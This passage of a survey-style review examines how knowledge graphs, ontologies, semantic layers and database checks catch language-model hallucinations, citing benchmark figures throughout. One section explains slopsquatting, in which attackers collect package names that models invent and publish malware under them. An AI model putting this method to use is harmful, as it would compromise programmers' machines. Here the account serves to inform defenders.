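| BioGPT | 78% → 80% | 40% → 45% | 38% → 42% |

The gains are modest, and Llama 3 and Qwen gained nothing on the harder questions. GPT-5.1's eight-point gain amounts to five or six questions. Some of the percentages also can't be simple counts, since no whole number of correct answers out of 50 gives 95%, and none out of 70 rounds to 88%. Averages over several runs could produce such figures, but each model answers each question only once per mode in the published procedure.

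Sarabadani and colleagues conclude that grounding substantially reduces hallucination, but their figures do not establish this. They give hallucination rates only for the mode without a graph, from 7% for GPT-5.1 to 30% for BioGPT. They also count any claim missing from the graph as a hallucination, even if it is true. By that definition, an answer from a graph query can hardly be a hallucination, even when the query was wrong.

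BioGPT's queries were valid 89% of the time but returned the right result only 63% of the time. A valid query that was wrong could return real facts that answered a different question.

The reference answers come from the same graphs, so the test cannot detect errors in the graphs. This matters most for GDPKG-LLM, one of the five graphs, which two of the three authors had helped build using language models.

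### Graphs that a language model builds

Knowledge graphs differ in where their facts come from. People add and correct statements in Wikidata, often with references. Many companies instead have a language model extract a graph from their own documents.

Microsoft's GraphRAG (2024) is the best-known method of this kind. A language model reads each passage and lists the people, places and other entities in it, and the relations between them. A program merges entries with the same name, then groups closely connected entities into "communities", and the model writes a summary of each community. For a broad question, such as "What are the main themes in these thousand case reports?", the model drafts a partial answer from each summary and combines the most useful drafts. For a narrow question, the system finds the matching entities, then collects the entities connected to them and the original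 passages.

A knowledge graph that a language model builds from documents can be used to answer broad questions that no single passage covers. But the model's own errors can enter the graph. Suppose doctors report that they first suspected the gene HPD as the cause of alkaptonuria and then ruled it out. If the model records (HPD, causes, alkaptonuria), the triple looks like one that an expert has checked, and later answers may cite it as evidence. Merging entries by name can also combine two people into one.

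Even accurate extraction loses information. *How to Mitigate Information Loss in Knowledge Graphs for GraphRAG* (2025) describes how turning text into triples discards context and leaves relations missing or incomplete. For example, the triple (drug, treats, disease) omits the dose and the kind of patient it worked for. Linking each triple to its source passage lets a user check it against the original text. An extracted graph is therefore better used as an index to the documents than as an independent source.

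### What happens when facts are missing?

Every large knowledge graph has gaps, and researchers measure their effect by deleting triples and asking the same questions again. *Generate-on-Graph* (2024) introduced such a test for WebQSP and CWQ by randomly deleting triples on the path to the answer. Without the triple (Cupertino, timezone, Pacific Standard Time), for example, a system has to recall the time zone from its weights or infer it from other triples. To fill such gaps, the paper proposes letting the language model generate the missing facts.

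That brings back the original problem, because the model may make up the missing fact. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026), which uses the same kind of test, describes a related "provenance gap", where the user has no source for a triple the model fills in, even if the triple is correct.

El Khatib and Difallah (2026), in *Explore-over-Graph*, instead fill gaps using patterns in the graph. Their method uses statistics about which relations each type of entity usually has, and embeddings to suggest plausible missing entities. The language model only chooses among the suggestions. On incomplete graphs, the method beat comparable ones with several language models, and El Khatib and Difallah conclude that a stronger model alone does not make up for missing facts. But a suggestion that fits the pattern can still be false. For example, HPD would be a plausible but wrong candidate for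 the missing gene in alkaptonuria.

Where triples are missing matters more than how many are missing. In *MissDiag*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave 13 systems 1,050 questions, each with a small graph of relevant triples, and removed up to 30% of the triples in different ways. They measured F1, which combines the share of a system's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds. The table shows how many F1 points each system lost, with negative numbers for gains.

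| System | F1 with all triples | Random triples removed | Triples near the question's subject removed | Triples near the answer removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReaRev | 80.8 | 4.5 | −1.2 | 11.9 |
| ToG | 79.5 | 7.0 | 3.9 | 11.4 |
| Generate-on-Graph | 81.7 | 12.1 | 2.3 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with the triples as text | 85.3 | 11.1 | 3.0 | 21.3 |

All 13 systems performed worst when the missing triples were near the answer. Removing triples near the subject did little harm and helped some systems, perhaps by removing distractions. ReaRev, a graph neural network, was about as robust as ToG.

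Generate-on-Graph lost more than ToG, although it is designed to handle gaps in the graph. Both used the small Qwen model in the last row, which may have had too few facts in its weights to fill the gaps. With all triples present, that model did better by reading them directly than by using ToG or Generate-on-Graph. Exploring a graph step by step probably helps only when the relevant part is too large to fit in the input.

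It matters to users whether a system reports that it cannot find a missing fact or invents an answer. These tests don't measure this, because an abstention and a wrong answer both get an F1 of zero.

### Outdated facts and unsuitable questions

A system can carry out every step correctly and still give a false answer if the graph is out of date. Terrenzi and Ayvaz illustrate their agent with a WebQSP question about who coaches Inter Milan. The agent found 73 records of managers, kept the three that seemed current, and chose Walter Mazzarri, who started in 2013 but left the club in 2014. WebQSP's own reference answer for the current president of Peru is Ollanta Humala, whose term ended in 2016.

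A path from an outdated graph may mislead users more than an answer without evidence, because they see a source. Including a start date at least shows how old a record is. A single triple such as (Inter Milan, manager, Walter Mazzarri) has no place for dates, but Freebase can store them by giving each period as manager its own node, linked to the person, the club and the dates.

Other questions do not fit triples. WebQSP includes questions about what inspired Michael Jackson to become a singer and what to do in Atlanta with children today. The first needs an explanation, and the second needs opinions and information about current events. A system that must return an entity from the graph can only answer such questions badly or decline them.

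### When the answer departs from the retrieved facts

Models also make errors when the right triples are in their input. In *Detecting Hallucinations for Large Language Model-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people label the answers that ToG and two other graph methods gave to three sets of questions. On average, 29.65% of the answers contained a statement that contradicted the facts or the retrieved triples.

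One question asked for a business conference sponsored by the company PLS Inc. The triples listed several sponsored events but identified only MarketMakers as a business conference. Instead of using that fact, the model chose Dealmakers Expo because its name sounded like a business event.

Zhu and colleagues built LUCID, a detector for such errors. It measures the model's attention to each entity and relation while it writes the answer, and how similar in meaning each relation is to the question. A graph neural network combines these measurements with the structure of the retrieved triples and estimates the probability of a hallucination. LUCID outperformed 15 other detectors on nine sets of answers. But it needs the model's internal attention scores, which the makers of most commercial chatbots do not provide.

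*KG-Guard* (Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz, 2026) avoids this requirement with a detector that uses only the question, the retrieved part of the graph and the proposed answers. The detector marks the nodes named in the question and those the model proposed as answers, adds a node for the question itself, and uses a graph neural network to assess each proposed answer.

In one test, Llama-4-Scout answered questions by choosing from nodes retrieved from a knowledge graph or replying "unknown". The model could not invent an entity, but many of its choices were still wrong.

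| Question set | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 48% | 46% | 6% |
| CWQ | 22% | 55% | 23% |
| PUGG (Polish) | 25% | 63% | 12% |

Restricting a model to entities in the graph therefore does not prevent false answers. The true error rates are probably lower than reported, because Sawczyn and colleagues counted every answer outside the reference list as a hallucination, and many reference answers in WebQSP and CWQ are faulty or incomplete.

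KG-Guard detected wrong answers with F1 scores of 82 on WebQSP, 87 on CWQ and 84 on PUGG. Labelling every answer wrong would score 66, 84 and 84, so by this measure the detector looks clearly useful only on WebQSP. Its advantage on the other two sets is larger when it is measured on how well it ranks answers by risk, where it scored 94 on CWQ and 90 on PUGG against a baseline of 72 on both.

Sawczyn and colleagues also told the model which answers KG-Guard had flagged and asked it to try again, up to five times. The share of questions with a fully correct set of answers rose from 43% to 60% on WebQSP and from 51% to 69% on CWQ, with most of the gain after the first retry. The retries use the same retrieved triples, so they cannot recover an answer that the search missed. KG-Guard also needs labelled examples from each system it checks, and if the labels come from faulty reference answers,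 it may learn to flag correct answers.

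## What can an ontology check, and what can it not?

LUCID and KG-Guard learn from labelled examples which answers are likely to be wrong. A program with an ontology can instead apply fixed rules about what kinds of facts are possible. Developers mainly use ontologies with language models to help a model write a database query, to check a query or claim for errors, and to look up the official identifiers of terms.

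### A small medical ontology

An ontology for the alkaptonuria example might contain these rules.

| Kind of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Subclass | Every metabolic disease is a disease |
| Domain (the class a relation's subjects belong to) | Only drugs treat things; only genes cause things |
| Range (the class its objects belong to) | Only diseases are treated or caused |
| Disjointness | Nothing is both a drug and a gene |
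| Identifier | HP:0001251 stands for ataxia, a loss of coordination |

A *reasoner* is a program that draws conclusions from such rules. If the data list alkaptonuria as a metabolic disease, the reasoner infers that it is a disease. It can also detect contradictions, but many false statements contain no contradiction.

| Statement | Fits the rules? | True? |
|---|---|---|
| (nitisinone, treats, alkaptonuria) | Yes | Yes |
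| (HGD, treats, alkaptonuria) | No, HGD is a gene | No |
| (aspirin, treats, alkaptonuria) | Yes | No |
| (HPD, causes, alkaptonuria) | Yes | No |

Any drug paired with any disease passes, so fitting the rules is hardly evidence that a statement is true.

In OWL, the standard language for ontologies, a domain rule alone does not forbid anything. Given (HGD, treats, alkaptonuria), a reasoner uses the rule to infer that HGD is a drug. It finds a contradiction only if another rule prevents anything from being both a drug and a gene, and ontologies often lack such rules. Many checking programs therefore use a stricter *closed-world* reading, in which a subject breaks the rule unless the data list it as a drug. This catches more errors but also rejects true statements about new drugs not yet listed.

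Ontologies also contain definitions in ordinary prose, which a reasoner cannot use. *OA-RAG* (2026) studies questions that require a language model to combine these definitions with the formal rules.

### Turning a question into a query

A model can use an ontology to query a database in three steps:

1. A program puts the question into the model's input, along with the ontology's classes and relations.
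2. The model writes a query in a formal language, usually SQL for tables or SPARQL for knowledge graphs.
3. The database executes the query and returns the result.

The facts then come from the database, though a faulty query can still return the wrong ones.

*A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs* (Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob, 2023) tested this on 43 questions about an insurance database with 13 tables. One question asks for the average time to settle a claim, by policy number. GPT-4 wrote either SQL from the table definitions or SPARQL from an ontology of the same data. An answer counted as correct if it matched the result of an expert's query.

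GPT-4 was right 16.7% of the time with SQL and 54.2% with the knowledge graph. When a question needed more than four tables, it was never right with SQL but was right in 36–39% of runs with the graph. Its SQL queries contained invented column names, values that were not in the database, and wrong links between tables. Its SPARQL queries to the graph contained no invented classes or relations, but some skipped a step in a path or reversed a relation.

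### Checking and repairing the query

Domain and range rules can catch a reversed relation. For example, a user might ask which policies an agent sold, and the model might write a query in which the agent is "sold by" the policy. Allemang and Sequeda (2024), in *Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering*, added a check based on these rules to the same system.

1. A program turns the query into triples, including (agent, sold by, policy).
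2. It finds in the ontology that the domain of "sold by" is Policy.
3. The query lists the subject as an Agent, which is not a subclass of Policy, so the program writes a sentence describing the violation.
4. The model receives the faulty query and this sentence, and rewrites the query.
5. The program checks the new query. If three repairs fail, the system returns "unknown" instead of an answer.

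The table compares the results of both experiments, all with GPT-4.

| System | Right | Unknown | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | 16.7% | – | 83.3% |
| Knowledge graph | 54.2% | – | 45.8% |
| Knowledge graph with check and repair | 72.6% | 8.0% | 19.4% |

The check more than halved the share of wrong answers, mostly through repair rather than abstention. But about 30% of the violations concerned only the form of the output, such as returning an internal code where a user would want a name.

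Without the check, 54% of runs gave the right answer, but only 43% passed the check at the first attempt and were right. The check may therefore have flagged some correct queries, but Allemang and Sequeda do not report how often. They also acknowledge that their rules treat classes as disjoint unless the ontology makes one a subclass of the other, which OWL does not guarantee. Both experiments come from data.world, a company that sells this kind of system.

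### What newer models achieve

Newer models write much better SQL. In *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, Ganz and Perigaud (2026) ran 11 of the insurance questions 20 times each. They work for dbt Labs, which sells a *semantic layer*, a formal description of a company's measures, entities and relations. The model chooses from this description, and a program writes the SQL.

| Method | GPT-4 (2023) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.3 Codex |
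|---|---|---|---|
| SQL written by the model | 32.7% | 64.5% | 64.5% |
| Semantic layer | 60.5% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| SQL, after adding three tables | – | 90.0% | 84.1% |
| Semantic layer, after adding three tables | – | 98.2% | 100% |

Before three tables were added, both newer models answered all eight questions that the semantic layer covered and none of the three that it did not. The new tables combined existing ones, which brought every question within the semantic layer's scope and made the SQL much easier to write. For questions outside its scope, the semantic layer returned an error message, while faulty SQL often returned a plausible but wrong number.

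The SQL scores from before the change may understate what the models can do. Bodo, which has a rival product, points out in *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt’s Semantic Layer Benchmark* that four of the 11 questions depend on a table missing from the definitions the models received.

Yi Ai (2026), in *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL*, tested a stricter system on the insurance questions with GPT-5.6-luna. The model picks concepts, measures and paths from lists, and a program builds the whole query. This prevents errors such as counting each premium once per claim when a query joins policies to both premiums and claims. The system answered 37 of 38 questions correctly in all three runs, compared with 21 when the model wrote the SQL itself. In 29 of its 114 runs, the model's own SQL executed normally but gave a wrong answer.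 Ai's system had no such runs, and refused once.

Ai developed the system while looking at these questions, so it may do worse on others. Ai also removed six questions after seeing the results, two of them because the benchmark's reference queries could count amounts more than once. On all 44 questions, the scores were 38 and 22.

Some of the benefit may come from writing down what business terms mean, which doesn't require formal logic. In *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 a four-kilobyte text about a retail database. Such a text might explain that "inventory" means the latest daily count, not a sum over time. With the text they were given, all three models improved from 46–51% accuracy on 100 questions to about 68%. Rumiantsau and Fokeev work for Cube, another vendor of semantic layers.

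Models have also improved at querying public knowledge graphs. *SPARQL-LLM in the TEXT2SPARQL 2026 Challenge* (2026) describes the system that won a contest in translating questions into SPARQL. The system gives the model information about the schema and examples of similar questions with their queries. Its F1 scores were between about 0.7 and 0.85.

In *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026) let models explore UniProt, a large catalogue of proteins, by running queries and reading the results. Claude Sonnet 5.5 correctly answered 96% of 210 questions generated from templates, and adding the official ontology to its input made almost no difference. A weaker model, Gemma-4-31B, improved from 16% to 44% with the ontology. But on 170 questions written by people, Sonnet answered only 12% correctly. The scoring required an exact match, so some of the answers marked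 wrong may have been partly right. Even so, high scores on generated questions are a poor guide to how well a model will answer a biologist's questions.

### How often are the checks themselves wrong?

Orzechowski and colleagues also measured how many correct answers the checks flag. They applied several checks to 3,383 answers from seven models. Of these answers, 15.5% were wrong, so flags placed at random would fall on wrong answers 15.5% of the time.

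| Check | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Share of flags on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official UniProt ontology | 19% | 17% | 17% |
| Ontology derived from the data | 8% | 4% | 30% |
| Allemang and Sequeda's eight rules | 88% | 90% | 15% |
| Their six rules without the two on output | 35% | 22% | 22% |
| Language model as judge | 40% | 16% | 31% |

The official ontology was hardly better than random flagging. Allemang and Sequeda's full set of rules flagged nearly everything, presumably because two of the rules forbid internal identifiers in the output, and correct answers about proteins often consist of such identifiers. A rule that helps with an insurance company's data can therefore be useless for a protein database.

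Two annotators examined 32 correct answers that had been flagged using the official ontologies of several graphs, and they agreed on the cause for 28. In 17 of these 28 cases, the query used a term that the data contain but the ontology does not declare. In the other 11, the cause was the closed-world reading.

The checks missed most errors because they compare a query with the ontology, not with the question. Orzechowski and colleagues illustrate this with the question "Who founded Dublin?" and a query that returns everyone born in Dublin. People have birthplaces and Dublin is a place, so the query breaks none of the ontology's rules. In a sample of 64 wrong answers that no check had flagged, the most common errors were following a wrong path through the graph and using a wrong filter or scope.

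The researchers also deliberately altered correct queries, for example by replacing a minimum with a maximum. Checking against the official ontology detected none of the 245 changes that altered the answer. A language model given both the question and the query detected all 41 that it judged.

When a check flagged an answer, the model that gave it tried again. Retries after the judge's flags corrected 40 wrong answers but made 83 correct ones wrong. Retries after the official ontology's flags corrected 28 and made five wrong, a small net gain. However, the ontology's many false alarms led to needless retries, and the median retry used about 66,000 tokens.

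### Looking up identifiers

Medical databases give each concept a code so that "ataxia" and "ataxic" lead to the same entry. The Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) does this for signs and symptoms, and the Gene Ontology (GO) for what gene products do and where in the cell they act. Like birthdays, these codes are arbitrary, so a model cannot work them out from a pattern.

In *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025) found that GPT-4o gave the correct identifier for 8.8% of 18,988 HPO terms and 17.8% of 4,023 GO terms for parts of the cell. About two fifths of the HPO terms and half of these GO terms had never been used to describe a protein or disease in the main databases, and GPT-4o got fewer than 1% of those right. *From Memorization to Generalization* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on pairs of terms and identifiers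 did not help models with unseen pairs from either ontology, but did help with gene symbols, which resemble the genes' names.

A code can exist in the ontology and still be wrong for the term it is given with. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Rare Disease Concept Normalization* describes how ChatGPT, asked in 2023 about "vascular dilatation", offered the nonexistent term "arterial dilation" with the code HP:0012824, which stands for "severity". A program that only checked whether the code existed would have accepted it. This may be why *An evaluation of GPT models for phenotype concept recognition* found few invented codes and concluded that hallucination was not a problem for the task. In *Enhancing the Accuracy of Human Phenotype Ontology Identification*, GPT-4o named 117 HPO terms from photographs of patients. Of these, 57% had the wrong code and 34% did not exist as terms.

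A program can avoid the problem by looking the identifier up. Caufield, Hegde and colleagues (2023), in *Structured prompt interrogation and recursive extraction of semantics (SPIRES)*, describe a method that is available in the software package OntoGPT:

1. A program gives the model a text and a template with fields to fill in, such as "disease" and "symptoms".
2. The model fills in the fields with words from the text.
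3. The program searches the chosen ontologies for each term and retrieves its identifier.
4. It checks that the identifier comes from an allowed vocabulary, so that a symptom field cannot contain a food code.
5. If the user wishes, it converts the result to OWL and runs a reasoner to look for contradictions.

In a test with 100 Gene Ontology terms, GPT-3.5 gave three correct identifiers from memory and 98 with SPIRES. GPT-4-turbo declined to give identifiers from memory but gave 97 correct ones with SPIRES.

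Lookup still depends on the words the model passes on. For 100 terms from MONDO, an ontology of diseases, SPIRES found 97 correct identifiers with GPT-3.5 but only 18 with GPT-4-turbo. Sometimes the model had changed the name, for example by shortening "UV-induced skin damage, susceptibility to" to "skin damage".

These tests used official names, but doctors' notes rarely do. *A simplified retriever to improve accuracy of phenotype normalizations* therefore retrieves 20 HPO terms of similar meaning and asks the model to choose one. Most of the remaining errors are errors of interpretation. *Automatic genetic phenotype normalization from dysmorphology physical examinations* analysed 105 errors by the best system in a competition on mapping doctors' observations to HPO. In 36 cases the system missed a finding, in 24 it reported a normal finding as abnormal, and in 45 it found the right passage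 but chose the wrong term, often one that was too general.

### Turning prose into relations

To check a claim in ordinary text against an ontology, a program must first turn it into a triple, which is harder than finding identifiers. Caufield and colleagues had SPIRES search 500 abstracts for statements that a chemical causes a disease. In the best configuration, 69% of the relations it extracted matched the reference set, but it found only 32% of the relations in that set. Some of the extracted relations that didn't match were correct but missing from the reference set.

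One title reported swelling in patients on an angiotensin-converting enzyme inhibitor, a class of blood-pressure drugs. The model extracted "lisinopril induces angio-oedema", naming one drug in that class. The claim is true according to other literature, but the title doesn't report it. An ontology check would accept the claim because lisinopril is a drug and angio-oedema is a disorder.

### Building and maintaining an ontology

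A useful ontology takes expert work. For Ai's system, someone had to describe 26 relations in the insurance data, including which ones distinguish a policy's holder from its seller and which ones can multiply rows in a query. The system must refuse any question that needs a relation nobody has described.

The ontology also has to match the data. UniProt's official ontology declares one property as a decimal number, although all 139 of its values are whole numbers. The ontology of Rhea, a database of biochemical reactions, omits four properties that each appear at least 15,000 times in the data, so the check based on it flagged 63% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's correct answers. For a private graph, an expert spent three hours matching 115 of the ontology's terms to the names in the data, and the check then flagged more correct answers than before.

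Language models can write ontologies cheaply, but the results vary. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote several for UniProt, each for less than a dollar. Three drafts based on the same summary of the data caught 7%, 9% and 43% of wrong answers, but also flagged 3%, 7% and 24% of correct ones. Models can make mistakes when they propose links between existing ontologies. *LLM-Assisted Discovery of Typed Semantic Links for Ontology Network Construction* (2026) found that most of a model's 85 invalid links joined similarly named concepts from different fields, such as "training" in machine learning and a procedure in microscopy.

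*GrOIL* (2026) compares an automatically built ontology with an existing one on whether insurance contracts cover certain events. Queries over the existing ontology got every answer right, which is unsurprising because the benchmark's own reference queries use that ontology. The automatically built ontology reached 86%, slightly below the 88% that the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, achieved by reading the contracts directly. However, queries over the ontology can be rerun and inspected.

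## What does checking answers against curated databases catch?

The false claim that the gene HPD causes alkaptonuria is consistent with an ontology in which genes can cause diseases. Checking the claim against a catalogue of genetic disorders can reveal the error, because the catalogue lists a different gene, HGD, for alkaptonuria. In *claim-by-claim validation*, a program makes comparisons like this after the model has written its answer.

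1. **Split the answer into claims.** "Alkaptonuria results from variants in HPD, which is on chromosome 12" contains two claims, one about the cause of the disease and one about the position of the gene.
2. **Match each claim to a record.** The program uses the name or identifier of the disease to find its entry in the catalogue, and does the same for the gene.
3. **Compare them.** The record may support the claim, contradict it, or contain nothing on the subject. The lookup can also fail, for example because a server does not respond.
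4. **Decide what to do.** The program can accept the claim, correct it, flag it for the reader, or withhold the answer.

Corrections need checking too. If the program replaces HPD with HGD, the second claim becomes false, because HGD is on chromosome 3.

Retrieval gives the model documents before it writes, but the model may misread or ignore them. Validation checks the finished text, so it can catch an error whatever its cause. The lookup is also more specific, because the claim already names a gene and a disease. But validation only examines what the model wrote, so it can miss something important that the answer left out.

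### Checking descriptions of genes

Biologists often end an experiment with a list of genes that seem to act together, and want to know what the genes have in common. *GeneAgent* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that asks GPT-4 to name the shared biological process and then checks the reply.

GPT-4 first writes a name and several paragraphs about the genes. The program turns the name into claims, for instance that ERBB2, KRAS and four other genes take part in a certain kind of signalling. It can search 18 expert-curated databases to look up what these genes do, and it labels each claim supported, partially supported or refuted. GPT-4 revises the name and text to reflect the results. The program then checks the revised name and text, and GPT-4 writes the final version.

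The researchers tested this on 1,106 gene sets with known names, each containing 3 to 456 genes. All the sets came out in 2023 or later, while GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. When a set came from one of the databases GeneAgent searches, the researchers blocked access to that database so the program could not copy the answer.

They measured how similar in meaning each proposed name was to the reference name, with 1 for a perfect match.

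| Source of the gene sets | Number of sets | GPT-4 alone | GeneAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene Ontology | 1,000 | 0.689 | 0.705 |
| Proteins in human cancers | 50 | 0.708 | 0.761 |
| Molecular Signatures Database | 56 | 0.722 | 0.736 |

The average gains are small, but GeneAgent produced more names that were nearly right. It scored above 0.9 on 170 sets, compared with 104 for GPT-4 alone, and matched the reference perfectly on 15, compared with 3. About 85% of its names still scored 0.9 or below. Names that scored between 0.7 and 0.9 were usually closer to a broader term than to the reference name.

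GeneAgent made 15,903 claims about the 1,106 sets. Of the claims it could look up, it supported 84%, partially supported 1%, refuted 8% and reached no clear verdict on 7%. It found unsupported claims in 794 sets and revised its output for 703 of them.

People reviewed 132 of these verdicts, from ten gene sets, and judged 122 (92%) correct. But they assessed whether each verdict followed from the evidence GeneAgent had retrieved, so a verdict could pass even if GeneAgent had searched the wrong database or the database was incomplete. Wang and colleagues found both problems among GeneAgent's worst results. It sometimes rejected a correct name because the databases contained too little information, and sometimes accepted a wrong one after consulting an unsuitable database.

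An answer can also pass every check and still be incomplete. In a separate test on seven new gene sets from mouse skin cancer cells, two experts mostly preferred GeneAgent's output to GPT-4's. For one set, however, GeneAgent proposed the name "cytosolic ribosome", which covered only 13 of the 49 genes and left out those for the ribosomes inside mitochondria, a different part of the cell.

### Invented software packages

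Programmers usually install *packages*, bundles of other people's code, from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. When a language model writes a program, it sometimes tells the user to install a package that does not exist. A registry is an ideal database for catching this error, because the standard install command can only fetch packages that the registry contains.

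Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models released between mid-2023 and mid-2024 for invented package names, using 576,000 samples of code. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented 205,474 different names in all.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same programming questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The rates ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, had a rate of 4.8%, so the best open models seem to have caught up with the commercial ones. The commercial models hardly improved on their predecessors, even though the old questions may now be in their training data, which would tend to lower the rates.

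Small models are still much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models, some with fewer than two billion parameters, invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named. Giving them retrieved information before they wrote code reduced this to 11.5%. Looking up the names in the package registry afterwards could catch most of the remaining inventions, as long as nobody has registered those names.

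### How an attacker can make the check pass

Anyone with an email address can register a package on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload. This allows an attack called *slopsquatting*. An attacker asks popular models many programming questions, collects the package names they invent, and uploads malicious code under one of those names. When a model later suggests that name to a programmer, a registry lookup now finds the package, and the install command downloads the attacker's code.

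The attack depends on models inventing the same names repeatedly, which they do. Churilov found 104 names that all five models invented, although registry rules prevent outsiders from registering some of them. Asking enough questions to find such names would cost an attacker roughly $1,160.

Of 2,282 names that did not exist when the models suggested them, only 25 appeared in a registry within about six months. At least one of these carried malware, two were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. Researchers and defenders also reserve names, so a registration does not prove an attack. But at least 23 other names the models suggested had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

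The check can wrongly accept a registered name even without an attack. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) followed the lookup with a classifier based on ten features of a package's name and registry entry. Half of the packages their detector flagged were already on PyPI as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects, so the lookup alone would have accepted them.

Checking a package's registration date is another defence. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) counts a package as invented if someone first registered it after the model's training cutoff, since the model could not have learned about it in training. A company could hold back such packages until someone has inspected them, but this would also delay genuine new packages that a model had found through a web search.

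### Invented cases in court filings

In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has kept a public database of court decisions about such material since 2025. It contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

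The quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models and tools, and does not think the total is large, all things considered. The fall is consistent with tests in which newer models rarely invent references. But a decision can come months after the filing it concerns, so the most recent figures partly reflect older tools.

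The database also counts only what courts have noticed. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material, with a few exceptions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It therefore omits fake citations that no judge or opponent looked up.

Legal citations take little work to look up. The non-profit Free Law Project runs a service that compares every citation in a document with more than 18 million in its collection and flags those it cannot find. A lawyer still has to check the flagged citations, since they could refer to real cases outside the collection.

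### Invented references in medical papers

Checking scientific references takes more steps, because authors abbreviate titles and make ordinary mistakes. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026) reports an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026.

1. A program selected the references that came with an identifier from PubMed, the main index of medical research.
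2. It retrieved the record with that identifier and compared it with the reference.
3. If the two did not match, a set of rules and a language model filtered out differences of format, such as a shortened title.
4. The program searched for the remaining references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. If any of them contained the work, the authors had merely given the wrong identifier. If none did, the reference counted as fabricated.

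The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference. That rose to about one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

Asking a language model whether a reference is real works badly, though it would be simpler than checking a database. The 13 models tested in *GhostCite* (2026) were right only 38% of the time on average, and most did worse than a coin toss. *HALLMARK* (2026) found that most models tend to flag genuine papers as fake if they were published after the model's training cutoff.

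### Precision, recall and coverage

We can measure how well a validator works by its precision, recall and coverage. *Precision* is the share of its flags that fall on real errors. *Recall* is the share of errors that it flags, counting only errors in the claims it checks. *Coverage* here means the share of all claims that it can check.

*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) gives enough detail to calculate all three. It examined 9,281 references in 50 survey papers about language models. Of these, 261 were web pages, software and similar items, and lookups failed for another eight, which left 9,012 to check. An automated first pass flagged references that it could not find or whose identifier belonged to another work. İlter then reviewed all the doubtful references, including many that the first pass had not flagged, and judged 13 to be fabricated.

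| | Fabricated | Not fabricated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the first pass | 5 | 44 | 49 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 8,955 | 8,963 |
| Total checked | 13 | 8,999 | 9,012 |

- precision = 5/49, or about 10%
- recall = 5/13, or about 38%
- coverage = 9,012/9,281, or about 97%

The true recall may be even lower, because nobody reviewed the 8,645 references that the program accepted as matching a record. The high coverage shows only that the program had something to compare the references with.

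The first pass missed eight fabrications because their titles resembled those of real works. İlter calls nine of the 13 *chimeric*, meaning they combine parts of real publications into one that does not exist. For example, one reference had the correct identifier for a real paper about a method called Self-Refine, but it had invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. A program that only tested whether the identifier worked would have accepted it.

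Low precision is hard to avoid when errors are rare. If a share π of the references are fabricated, and a checker flags a share r of those (its recall) and a share f of the genuine ones, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

*HALLMARK* tested 13 citation checkers, which wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 70.2% of real references. Suppose a checker catches every fabrication and wrongly flags 4.3% of real references. In a test where half the references are fabricated, 96% of the references it flags would be fabrications. If one in a thousand is fabricated, which may be closer to the rate in published papers, that share drops to about 2%. A typical paper with 50 references would then produce about two false alarms.

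Further checks on the flagged references can fix this. In the biomedical audit, three reviewers examined a sample of 500 entries and found 91% precision after all the filters. The audit did not measure recall, so it does not show how many fabricated references the filters removed or the first comparison missed.

The audit checked 97.1 million of 125.6 million references, or 77%, and left out those without a PubMed identifier. Topaz and colleagues say most of these were probably websites, books and reports. But an invented paper has no identifier of its own, so the audit could detect the fabrication only if the reference included another paper's identifier. The unchecked 23% may therefore contain most of the fabricated references.

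Other counts support this suspicion. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao and colleagues estimated that 8,140 references to nonexistent works appeared in August 2025 alone in PubMed Central, the archive from which the biomedical audit took its papers. That is twice what the audit found in three years. They searched for references by title, whether or not the references had an identifier, and subtracted the rate of unmatched references from before language models were widely used. The estimate covers a larger part of the archive and depends on that baseline, but these differences are unlikely to explain the gap.

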